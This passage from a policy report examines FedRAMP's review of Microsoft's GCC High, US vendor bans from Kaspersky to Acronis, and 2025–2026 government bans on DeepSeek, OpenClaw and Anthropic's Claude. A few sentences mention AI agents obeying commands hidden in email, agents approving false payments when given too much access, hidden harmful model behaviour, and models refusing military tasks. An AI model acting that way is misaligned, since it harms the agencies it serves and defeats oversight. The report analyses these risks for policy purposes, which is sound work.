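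Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, never received the 2024 team's feedback and has met the conditions of the approval. GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP had made significant reforms since 2020, and that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide.

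None of this proves that GCC High was insecure. After nearly five years the reviewers still could not tell, and they approved it anyway.

### Assessors paid by the company they assess

Because providers choose and pay their assessors, an assessor that is hard on its clients may lose business to one that is not.

Coalfire and then Kratos assessed GCC High. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms admitted privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos nevertheless recommended the product in its official report. The firm strongly denies that it would approve something it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. Coalfire did not comment.

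FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on such doubts in confidence because it knew they might not want to raise them in front of a client. This gave the reviewers useful warnings. But agencies were supposed to be able to rely on the official report, and an agency that read only that report would not have seen the warnings.

GSA responds that payment by the provider "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should report any problem in a formal finding. FedRAMP can also discipline assessors. It placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation, although Kratos disagreed with the decision. Such discipline only works if FedRAMP has enough staff to check the assessors' work, and it now has far fewer people than at the start of 2025.

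Even strict assessors depend on what companies let them see. Federal prosecutors have charged a former Accenture employee with misleading agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform. They allege that she hid deficiencies from assessors and told colleagues to conceal the true state of the system during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors have not charged, says it brought the matter to the government itself.

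Under 20x the provider still hires the assessor, but the evidence includes automated checks that run every day, which are harder to embellish than a written description. In its review of the second pilot, FedRAMP noted that packages moved faster when the assessor had reviewed the code behind the provider's checks. It also found that assessors needed more guidance.

Automated checks probably wouldn't have settled the argument over GCC High. A script can confirm that a known link is encrypted, but it can't test a link that the provider has left off its map of the system. Because the provider writes the checks, an independent assessor still has to look for what they omit, and the assessor's employer still wants the provider's business.

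### When use runs ahead of review

Refusing GCC High became much harder for FedRAMP as its review went on. In April 2020, a refusal would mainly have affected the Justice Department. By late 2024, it would have disrupted several agencies and their contractors. The reviewers knew this, and they still had not received the missing evidence.

A strict rule against using a product before its final review would have prevented this, but it would also have kept Justice for years in its old data centres, which it considered worse than Microsoft's cloud. A firm deadline for the diagrams might have done less harm, because FedRAMP would have had to decide while few agencies depended on the answer. Instead, FedRAMP kept requesting the diagrams for three and a half years before it ended the review.

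FedRAMP 20x removes one cause of the problem, because a product no longer needs a government customer to get a full review. Quicker decisions also leave less time for dependence to build up. According to FedRAMP's change log, the Marketplace has since July 2026 had a status for certified services that are fixing problems and a marker for those under a corrective action plan. These let the programme respond publicly without withdrawing a certificate.

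The early AI services could still put FedRAMP in a similar position, because products with pilot certificates are already in wide use. If one of them fell short of the full 2026 rules, FedRAMP would have to disrupt the product's users or make an exception. The pressure to make an exception could be stronger with agents, because an agency that had handed its purchasing work to an agent and reassigned the staff would find it hard to switch the agent off.

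GSA's position is that FedRAMP does not decide whether a service is secure enough, which leaves that judgement to the agencies. Many agencies lack the staff to make it, and the problem continues after approval. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GAO urged three agencies to monitor their cloud services fully. If FedRAMP forwards a package with a warning, and the agency takes the certificate as proof that someone has checked, nobody has decided whether the service is secure enough.

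### Intrusions through software the government had accepted

Russian state hackers spent much of 2020 inside federal networks, stealing data and emails from several agencies. The victims included the Justice Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The hackers got in through software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and then exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product. ProPublica reported that a Microsoft engineer had repeatedly warned about the weakness and that the company had declined for years to fix it. Microsoft says that it reviewed the issue several times and weighs many factors in such decisions.

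The SolarWinds product ran on the agencies' own networks and was not a cloud service, so the attack is evidence about ordinary agency authorization rather than FedRAMP. Officials had accepted the risk of systems that contained a trusted supplier's software, and when attackers compromised the supplier, they gained a way into many of those systems at once.

In 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into a Microsoft product that FedRAMP had approved. They got into Exchange Online accounts in GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, and took emails from the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and other senior officials. They used a Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that open a mailbox, so they did not need the victims' passwords. The White House's chief information security officer asked FedRAMP for a briefing. FedRAMP's interim director concluded from the call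 that the programme would face political pressure if hackers broke into any service it had approved, and he ended the GCC High review within months.

One breach of an approved service is too little evidence to judge whether approval works. Microsoft's government cloud is an unusually attractive target, and nobody knows how many attacks FedRAMP's requirements have stopped. A fair test would compare breach rates for approved and unapproved services that hold similar data. But the intrusion does show a risk of having many agencies rely on one review, because any flaw the review misses can affect all of them.

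The approval process also missed facts that mattered to particular customers. The Justice Department generally barred anyone but US citizens from maintaining its systems. In 2025 it learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft was using engineers in China to service its cloud, including GCC High. The security plan Microsoft had given the department did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using engineers in China to service government systems.

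When CISA issued an emergency directive in 2025, FedRAMP's messages about it "systematically failed" to reach approved providers because of badly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems, according to FedRAMP (2026). FedRAMP now requires providers to receive and answer its messages, and tests whether they do.

### Australia's decision to close its list

Australia ended central certification of cloud services in 2020. Until then, the Australian Signals Directorate had certified services itself and listed them on its Certified Cloud Services List. When it closed the list, it left each agency to decide which services to use, with the help of reports from private assessors the directorate endorses.

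This removed the queue for a government certificate and the temptation to treat the certificate as a guarantee. FedRAMP has moved partway in the same direction by insisting that agencies are responsible for the risk, although it has kept its Marketplace and its reviewers. Closing a list does not make assessors more independent, since the provider usually still hires them, or make a service easier to abandon once an agency relies on it. It also removes a central reviewer who might notice what an assessor left out. A large department may have specialists who can replace that reviewer, but a small agency probably doesn't.

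## How governments ban a vendor's software, and what the bans achieved

The United States has used four legal instruments to ban particular vendors' products. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) acted against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky with a binding operational directive, which civilian agencies must follow. In 2018 Congress passed a procurement law, Section 889, against Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese makers of telecommunications and video equipment. In 2022 Congress ordered the video app TikTok off government devices. The newest instrument is an exclusion order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets three senior officials ban a supplier without further action by Congress.

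| | Kaspersky directive | Section 889 | TikTok device rule | Exclusion order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Congress | Congress; the White House budget office writes the rules | Secretary of Homeland Security, Secretary of Defense or Director of National Intelligence |
| Evidence | A "known or reasonably suspected" security risk | Whatever persuades Congress | Whatever persuades Congress | A supply-chain risk; the first public order gave no reason |
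| Deadline | Start removal after 90 days | August 2019 for purchases, August 2020 for contractors' own use | 30 days from the budget office's memo of February 2023 | Set in each order |
| Exceptions | National security systems; Kaspersky code in other firms' products | Some network connections, such as roaming; temporary waivers | Law enforcement, national security, security research | Waivers on request |
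| Appeal | Written response to DHS, then the courts | Courts only | Courts only | Written response, then a federal appeals court |

### Finding and removing Kaspersky

DHS gave three reasons for the directive. Certain Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence. Russian law let the intelligence services compel the company's help and intercept its traffic on Russian networks. Antivirus software also has broad access to the computer it protects, which an attacker could exploit. Under the legal test quoted in the Federal Register (2017), DHS needed only a reasonable suspicion of a risk and did not have to show that anyone had misused the software.

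The acting secretary signed the directive on 13 September 2017. CISA's *BOD 17-01* reproduces the text, which set out three steps:

- **Find.** Within 30 days, each agency had to search its systems and report which Kaspersky products it had found, on how many computers and other devices, and how it had searched.
- **Plan.** Within 60 days, it had to send DHS a removal plan. The plan covered the work those machines did, any security functions the agency would lose, possible replacements and the cost.
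- **Remove.** After 90 days, it had to start carrying out the plan and report every 30 days until it had finished. The directive set no date for finishing.

Kaspersky had about two months to respond in writing, and DHS reserved the right to change its decision if it received new information. DHS confirmed the directive in December.

By the time of a congressional hearing on 14 November, 96 of 102 agencies had reported, and about 15 percent of those had found Kaspersky products. Jeanette Manfra, the DHS official in charge of the work, testified that the software had mostly come bundled with other purchases, so agencies often did not know they were buying it (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity*, 2018). NASA had no record of paying for Kaspersky, but since 2013 it had found a small number of machines with the software already installed.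 It had removed those copies before the directive and reported in October that none remained.

The six agencies that had not reported were very small. Some had only six to ten employees and no tools for searching their systems, so DHS was helping them. The Defense Department was largely exempt, but it searched anyway and found no listed products.

Manfra told the committee that DHS had no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky products had led to a breach of government systems, though its review was still under way. Kaspersky Lab later argued in a court filing that DHS had conceded in its final decision to having no evidence of any breach or wrongdoing by the company. Manfra declined to discuss the best-known allegation. The New York Times had reported that Russian hackers used Kaspersky software to steal classified files from the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security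 Agency, a machine that no agency would have searched.

Congress then passed a broader ban in Section 1634 of the annual defence act. From 1 October 2018, the whole federal government was barred from using anything Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". The ban covered national security systems and Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, both of which DHS had left out. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling antivirus and other cybersecurity products to anyone in the United States.

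### How the courts ruled

Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the statute. It argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The government conceded that the law singled out Kaspersky, so the claim depended on whether the ban was a punishment.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously for the government in November 2018. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Tatel (2018) wrote that the ban was "prophylactic, not punitive" and compared it to a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere. He reasoned that Congress did not have to wait for a threat to do provable harm, because the chance of an intrusion was "not insignificant" and the damage could have been great.

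Kaspersky had suggested milder measures, including an expiry date and the normal procedure for debarring a contractor. Tatel answered that debarment only stops new contracts. Copies that agencies had already bought would have stayed on their computers, and contractors could still have used the software in some of their federal work.

The court dismissed the suit against the directive without considering its merits, because the statute would have banned the same products even if Kaspersky had won. The court treated the record of the congressional hearings only as evidence of what Congress had heard, not of whether it was true. Kaspersky therefore lost its federal business without any court deciding whether its software had helped Russian intelligence. Huawei challenged Section 889 on similar grounds and lost in a Texas federal court in 2020.

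### Bans on purchases, phones and suppliers

Part A of Section 889 bars agencies from buying equipment or services that rely on the five companies' banned products as a substantial or essential component. Part B bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such products itself, even in work unrelated to the government. A furniture supplier with banned cameras at its warehouse could lose its federal sales. The rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08; Introduction* (2020) applies to contracts of any size, but Part B does not extend to subcontractors.

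Bidders have to make a "reasonable inquiry" and then declare whether they use the banned equipment. The inquiry covers information they already have and does not require an audit. Under Part B, the head of an agency could grant a one-time waiver to a bidder that justified the delay, listed all the banned equipment in its supply chain and supplied a plan for phasing it out. Those waivers had to end by 13 August 2022, though the Director of National Intelligence can separately grant later ones.

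The No TikTok on Government Devices Act covers only TikTok and any successor from ByteDance, its owner at the time. The White House budget office gave agencies 30 days to remove the app and block their networks from connecting to it. A June 2023 contracting rule extended the ban to devices that contractors use in federal work, including phones their employees own. Agencies can enforce the ban relatively easily on phones they manage, because they can see which apps are installed. But the ban does not cover a civil servant's private phone, even if they bring it to the office.

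Exclusion orders were supposed to provide a standing procedure, so that Congress would not have to pass a law to ban each supplier. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, can act on a referral from a member, a request from another government body or credible information from anyone else. It notifies the company, which has 30 days to respond. If the council recommends a ban, each of the three officials in the table can order one for the systems under their authority.

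Congress created this procedure in 2018, but the first public order did not appear until September 2025. In it, the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), the order took effect in July, has no end date and covers the intelligence agencies and systems that hold an especially sensitive kind of classified information. Other agencies can adopt it, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. Contractors have to check for new orders at least every three months.

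The Acronis order gives no reason for excluding the company, as National Law Review points out. The order may rest on good intelligence, but its public text doesn't help an agency decide whether to adopt it or whether a similar product is safe.

### What the bans cost

The Kaspersky directive required agencies to estimate their replacement costs, but neither the directive nor the November hearing gives a total. The total cost was probably modest, since few agencies had the software and other antivirus products were easy to buy. NASA and the Defense Department already used Symantec.

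Officials forecast that Part B of Section 889 would cost far more, at $11 billion in the first year and just over $2 billion in each later year. Nextgov's *Cutting Chinese Suppliers from Government Supply Chains Will Cost Billions Every Year* (2020) describes this as a cost to the government, while the law firm Holland & Knight (2020) describes it as companies' cost of compliance. Both could be partly right, because contractors can pass costs on in their prices. The forecast was made before the rule took effect, so it doesn't show what anyone actually spent.

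The best spending records come from a separate programme that paid telephone and internet carriers rather than federal agencies. Under a 2019 law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reimburses carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of Huawei and ZTE equipment in their networks. Most recipients had two million customers or fewer.

The FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. Congress did not authorize the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024, and the FCC borrowed the money from the Treasury in March 2025. By the end of May 2026, the FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reports that carriers had finished 53 of 126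 projects, up from 13 in the previous December's report. Most of the unfinished projects received extensions shortly before their deadline of 8 May.

Carriers faced obstacles besides money. In the latest round of 80 status updates, about 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, about 15 percent reported labour shortages, about 15 percent reported bad weather, and 11 percent reported trouble with permits or site access. The FCC has since repaid the loan with proceeds from a spectrum auction, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026) reports.

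An agency can remove a program much faster than a carrier can rebuild a mobile network, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of banning software. But they do show the risk of banning something people depend on before paying to replace it. For years, small carriers kept running equipment that the government had declared a national security risk, partly because they lacked the money to remove it.

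### Where the bans broke down

GSA runs the government's largest catalogue of commercial products, so it had to keep banned goods out. It relied mainly on vendors to certify that they did not provide or use banned equipment, and on a keyword search of its online shop about once a quarter.

The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items, Putting Customers at Risk* (2023) found both vendor certification and the searches for banned items inadequate. Between November 2018 and February 2022, the searches flagged 2,787 items, of which specialists judged 32 to be banned. These included computer monitors and antivirus software and were on 23 contracts. In every case, the vendor had certified that it offered no banned items. The auditors then examined 34 contracts themselves and found banned items on the price lists of four.

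GSA was also slow to act on what it found. When it found a banned item, it hid the listing in its online shop, but the item could stay on the vendor's price list, where agencies could still buy it. One reseller put a banned item back in the shop several times over about a year. GSA had no procedure for telling agencies that they had bought something banned, so an agency could have kept using it without knowing. At first GSA also left the named companies' subsidiaries and affiliates out of its searches, although the law covers them. GSA agreed to the auditors' recommendations.

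Banned software is harder to find when it is a component of another product. In May 2018 the Secretary of Homeland Security told Congress that many contractors had not known their systems contained embedded Kaspersky software, according to Nextgov's *New federal contracting rule cuts off Kaspersky* (2018). Contractors asked for a list of banned products, but the government declined, partly because other companies' products may add or drop Kaspersky code over time, as the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019) explains. Software does change this way, but without a list each contractor had to search for the code on its own.

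A security specialist advised the House committee that an ordinary uninstall may leave parts of a program behind, and recommended replacing the hard drive as well. But NASA's chief information officer testified that the right approach would depend on the computer.

Staff can also work around purchasing rules. In 2022, GSA technology staff used "egregiously flawed" information to justify buying 150 Chinese-made videoconference cameras with known security weaknesses, MeriTalk reported. An employee alerted the inspector general after GSA bought them. The purchase broke a trade law on where products are made, not a vendor ban, but under both kinds of rule the approving official often relies on the people who want the product for an honest description of it.

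### The case for a ban

Agencies can act on a ban quickly, but the decision to issue one can take years. DHS had inventories from 94 percent of agencies two months after it issued the Kaspersky directive, while FedRAMP spent almost five years on GCC High. However, Manfra had first dealt with concerns about Kaspersky around 2014. Intelligence reports had also led the Defense Department to decide against using the software, probably at least a couple of years before the hearing, and its witness knew of no warning to other agencies. Kaspersky stayed on government-wide contracts until July 2017. The first public order under the supply-chain act came seven years after the act, which also suggests that a standing legal power does not guarantee quick decisions.

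A ban is also meant to be clear. An official who sees the Kaspersky name on a product knows what to do without technical training. Bans are much less clear for embedded code, subsidiaries and suppliers' suppliers. Contractors also have to follow several bans with different scopes, which is one reason for a proposal, described by Inside Government Contracts, to combine the supply-chain rules in one part of the federal purchasing regulations.

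The best argument for a ban is that the government does not have to prove a flaw first. A hostile intelligence service that gained access through antivirus software would try to leave no trace, so a rule that required proof of a breach might protect agencies only after they had lost their data. Kaspersky was a good candidate for a ban because its software had deep access, the possible harm was severe, and replacements were cheap. The case for a ban is weaker when an agency would lose something it cannot easily replace, as the small carriers' experience with Huawei equipment suggests.

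Without proof of a flaw, it is also hard to tell whether the ban worked. Agencies removed Kaspersky products and stopped buying them. But DHS had found no conclusive evidence of a breach before the ban, so an absence of known breaches afterwards does not show that the ban prevented any. The company could fix a faulty product and ask for a new test, but it can't easily disprove a suspicion about what a foreign government might one day force it to do.

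### An owner's loyalties and a program's access

Two of DHS's three reasons for banning Kaspersky concerned Russia. The third, that antivirus software has broad access to the computers it runs on, applied equally to the products that replaced Kaspersky's. Switching to an American competitor ended Russia's legal hold over an agency's supplier, but the agency still had a program that could read its files and that an attacker could try to take over.

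Buying from an American supplier does not rule out foreign interference either, as the SolarWinds attack showed. At the 2017 hearing, a congressman cited a Reuters report that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a Russian defence agency examine the source code of ArcSight, a security product the US military also used, in order to sell it to Russia's public sector. A ban based on ownership would not have covered SolarWinds or Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

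Ownership still matters for an AI agent because the company behind it can change the model, may receive every document the agent reads, and may have to obey a government that wants those documents. It is reasonable to exclude some suppliers for these reasons, and governments have since banned AI products on such grounds. But an agent from a trusted supplier can also follow a command hidden in an email, or approve a false payment because someone gave it too much access. An agency that bans one vendor's agent but gives another vendor's agent the same permissions still faces both dangers.

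Governments can limit a ban to certain systems, as the Acronis order shows, but within those systems the order applies to all of the company's products. An agency that wants an agent to look up suppliers but never pay them needs a rule about what the agent can do, whoever made it, and none of the four instruments contains one.

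## Bans on AI models and agents since 2025

Since early 2025, governments have banned DeepSeek's models because the company is Chinese, and the US government has ordered its agencies to drop Anthropic's Claude models after the company refused to lift two conditions on military use. China has restricted the AI agent OpenClaw on office computers for security reasons, the only one of these measures taken in response to what an agent can do.

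### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 for a free chatbot and models that anyone can download and run. At the end of that month, Taiwan told its public agencies not to use DeepSeek. On 4 February, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems and devices and to block new installations. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers that month over worries about data collection and leaks, according to Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

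In the United States, individual agencies and states acted first. Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) lists the Commerce Department, the Navy, New York, Tennessee and Virginia among those that banned DeepSeek from government devices. However, TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the Navy's January 2025 warning restated a broader existing restriction on using public generative AI, including ChatGPT, for official work.

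In July 2026, the Secretary of Homeland Security issued an order on DeepSeek to all federal civilian agencies, under the same supply-chain law as the Acronis order. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and "immediately" remove the ones they have, or request an exception within 60 days. A request needs a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and CISA decides whether to grant it. Until agencies finish removing the products, DHS encourages them to monitor network traffic and log attempts to move data out. The order doesn't cover national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek on those used for intelligence.

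The order is dated 24 July, but DHS made it public only on 19 October, 87 days later, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date*. If the 60 days for requesting exceptions ran from the order's date, they ended on 22 September. Agencies had the order by then, but a company selling them software built on DeepSeek had no public notice that they would soon be unable to use its product.

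DHS's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own app and servers. The servers are in China, where the law gives authorities broad access to company systems, and the app collects personal information. DHS also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone version. These are good reasons to keep civil servants from typing government information into the app.

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An American company can download a DeepSeek model and run it on its own servers without sending prompts to China. For such products, DHS mainly argues that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". They could, and they might also have learned harmful behaviour that tests would miss, but the same is true of any model whose training an agency cannot inspect.

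Products built on DeepSeek are also much harder to find than the app. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking them as a major challenge. It isn't obvious which products count. DeepSeek has published versions of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, that it trained further on output from its own model. An agency might see "Llama" in a vendor's documents and have no reason to ask about DeepSeek. Agencies had a similar problem with embedded Kaspersky code, but a search for known files can find some of that code. The same search can't find a model that a vendor runs on its own servers, because the model leaves no files on the agency's computers.

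China's foreign ministry accused Washington of defining national security too broadly. Beijing has made similar accusations about American AI. In July 2026, it called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a security back door, according to *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026).

### OpenClaw in China

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their files, email and messaging apps. In March 2026 Chinese government agencies and state banks received notices telling them not to install it on office computers, though some notices only required staff to get approval first. Meanwhile, local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built products on OpenClaw.

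These policies are compatible, because a city can want a local AI agent industry and still not want an agent on the computer that holds its tax records. The danger comes from the agent's access to files and accounts, so replacing OpenClaw with a Chinese company's agent would not remove it.

The notices that required approval created more work for the government than the outright bans did, because someone had to judge each request. That person had to know what the agent would do and which accounts it would use. A bank without such a person could either refuse every request or approve them without much thought.

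Little is known about how well agencies and banks complied. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) described adoption as still surging in mid-April, about a month after the notices. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by the start of September the excitement had faded and the United States had more copies of OpenClaw running than China. Neither source separates government offices from other users. The restrictions may have contributed to the change, but people may also have lost interest, and American use may have grown faster.

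### Why the US government dropped Anthropic

The American dispute began as a contract negotiation. The Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the court's opinion as recounted in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

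Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon was entitled to choose its contractors and that Anthropic would help with a smooth transition if the Pentagon chose another company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the restrictions could compromise military operations. He and President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives.

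On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Between then and 3 March, the administration moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar military contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the government.

Several civilian agencies acted within days. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi, its shared AI platform for agencies, and from its standing purchasing contract. The Treasury said it was ending all use of Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services referred its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini, and the State Department switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was almost a year old.

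### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked key measures early in the case and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on the other designation on 25 September.

| Measure | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide ban on Anthropic's products | San Francisco | Blocked |
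| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | San Francisco | Blocked |
| Supply-chain designation under a defence procurement law | San Francisco | Struck down |
| Supply-chain designation under a second procurement law | Washington | Upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public views and had given it too little notice and no proper chance to respond. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Dent, 2026, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also held that the law behind the first designation is meant for threats such as sabotage and does not fit a vendor that openly insists on contract terms. She found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules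 Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

Kaspersky lost its case because the court saw the ban as a precaution, not a punishment. The company also had about two months to answer DHS in writing. Lin's ruling suggests that the government can't always ban a supplier on suspicion, at least when officials have publicly attacked the company for its opinions. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

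The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim and called the second designation reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an important operation.

Lin's opinion seems to support the opposite conclusion, since it describes the two restrictions as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them once the Pentagon was running Claude, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. But a model can also refuse a task because of its training, without its developer intervening. An agency can test for that before it relies on a model, though a test may miss the situation that matters. The Pentagon therefore had a legitimate question about how reliably Claude would perform a particular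 military task, but the government-wide ban would have removed Claude from offices that had no such task.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to the Associated Press article *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court. Lin's order against the government-wide ban was separate, and civilian agencies were buying from Anthropic again.

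On 9 September Anthropic said that its Fable 5.1 model was available on Claude for Government, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). GSA, which had dropped the company in February, signed a new agreement with it in October that gives agencies a 40 percent discount. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude. By the company's own count, weekly users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February, and use across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. These growth rates come without starting numbers, but they suggest that the ban had no lasting effect outside the military.

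A FedRAMP certificate covers the security of a cloud service, so it would not settle the Pentagon's objection, which was about what the company permits and what the model might refuse to do.

### The June 2026 suspension

The suspension of Anthropic models in June 2026 was separate from the February order, which specified what US agencies had to remove from their own systems. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, an opinion column in the South China Morning Post, describes the suspension as a US ban that cut off non-Americans from the company's latest models.

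Lo argued that the cut-off would advertise China's open-source models to the rest of the world. He has a point about dependence, because the US government can cut off a foreign ministry's agent if it runs on an American company's servers, but nobody abroad can switch off an open model that the ministry has downloaded. The ministry would have to weigh that advantage against the risks that led other governments to ban DeepSeek.

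### What removal costs an agency

Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Agencies' losses are harder to measure, because much of the loss is work that staff do more slowly or not at all.

After the State Department's switch, staff still had StateChat, but it ran on an older model. The difference may have been small for drafting a memo, but it would matter more to a team that had built something around Claude's particular strengths. Such a loss can be temporary. Health and Human Services sent its staff to other companies' chatbots in March and reportedly had OpenAI's newest models by late July.

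Security work could be a more serious loss. On 30 November, Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams for finding and fixing hidden vulnerabilities (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). As long as the Pentagon bars Anthropic's products from defence work, its own teams would have to use something else. How much they lose depends on how good the alternatives are, and a vendor's announcement is weak evidence of that.

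Replacing an agent's model also means redoing work. For the purchasing agent, staff would have to connect a new model to the email and payment systems, rewrite instructions tuned to the old one, and repeat the tests. A model that reads contracts equally well might still handle an ambiguous invoice differently. The authorizing official would have to decide whether the earlier approval still holds. Removing Kaspersky was simpler because another antivirus program could do the same job with little adjustment.

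The October agreement gives a rough idea of how much business a ban on one vendor could displace. Anthropic estimates that its discount will save the government $1 billion. Since the discount is 40 percent, that implies about $2.5 billion of use at list prices, for which agencies would pay about $1.5 billion over whatever period the estimate covers. This is a sales forecast and does not measure the cost of a ban, since agencies would spend most of that money with other suppliers. But they would have one fewer company to bargain with, and a fault or price rise at one of the remaining suppliers would affect more of the government.

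An agency can make a future ban less disruptive by keeping its instructions and test cases in a form that works with several models and occasionally trying a second model on the same tasks. This takes staff time, but it would also help if a vendor went out of business or withdrew an old model. The GSA agreement helps a little because agencies pay for what they use and have no minimum spend.

### Staff who use AI without permission

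Banning a chatbot from agencies' systems does not stop officials from asking it the same questions on their own phones. The DeepSeek order, for example, does not cover private computers or personal use, as Udinmwen's report notes.

Surveys suggest that many public employees started using AI before their employers had decided whether to allow it. In *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024), Bright and colleagues surveyed 938 people working in British education, health care, social work and emergency services. Twenty-two percent were using generative AI, and only 32 percent thought their workplace had clear guidance on it. Much of this use probably broke no rule because none existed. The survey predates today's agents.

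Australia's New South Wales Reconstruction Authority disclosed in October 2025 that a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet about flood-recovery programme applicants to ChatGPT, which the authority had not authorized. Up to 3,000 people may have been affected. The contractor apparently did not need technical skill or have to bypass any elaborate defence.

Unsanctioned agents could do more damage than unsanctioned chatbots. The spreadsheet contained only what one person chose to upload, but an agent with access to that person's email and shared folders could keep reading and sending documents after the person stopped paying attention. Network monitoring, which DHS recommends for DeepSeek, can detect traffic to a known company's servers. It is less likely to detect a downloaded model that runs entirely on a laptop, and it won't detect AI use on a private phone connected to a mobile network.

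An approved alternative should reduce the temptation to use unapproved tools, although neither the survey nor the Australian case tests this. The US House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 because it feared that congressional data would reach unapproved cloud services, then announced a Copilot rollout with added legal and data protections in September 2025. To find out whether such a change reduces unsanctioned use, an institution would have to measure that use before and after, which is difficult because people have good reason not to admit to breaking the rules.

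## Continuous monitoring after approval

The evidence behind an ATO starts to go out of date as soon as someone changes a setting, opens an account or replaces a model. Federal agencies therefore use continuous monitoring, in which staff collect and review security evidence for as long as a system runs. This matters more for AI agents than for most software, because an agency that can't fully test an agent beforehand has to notice quickly when it goes wrong. Despite the name, the checks can be periodic, and in mid-2026 most cloud services approved through FedRAMP's older route still scanned for weaknesses once a month.

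### From three-year renewals to ongoing authorization

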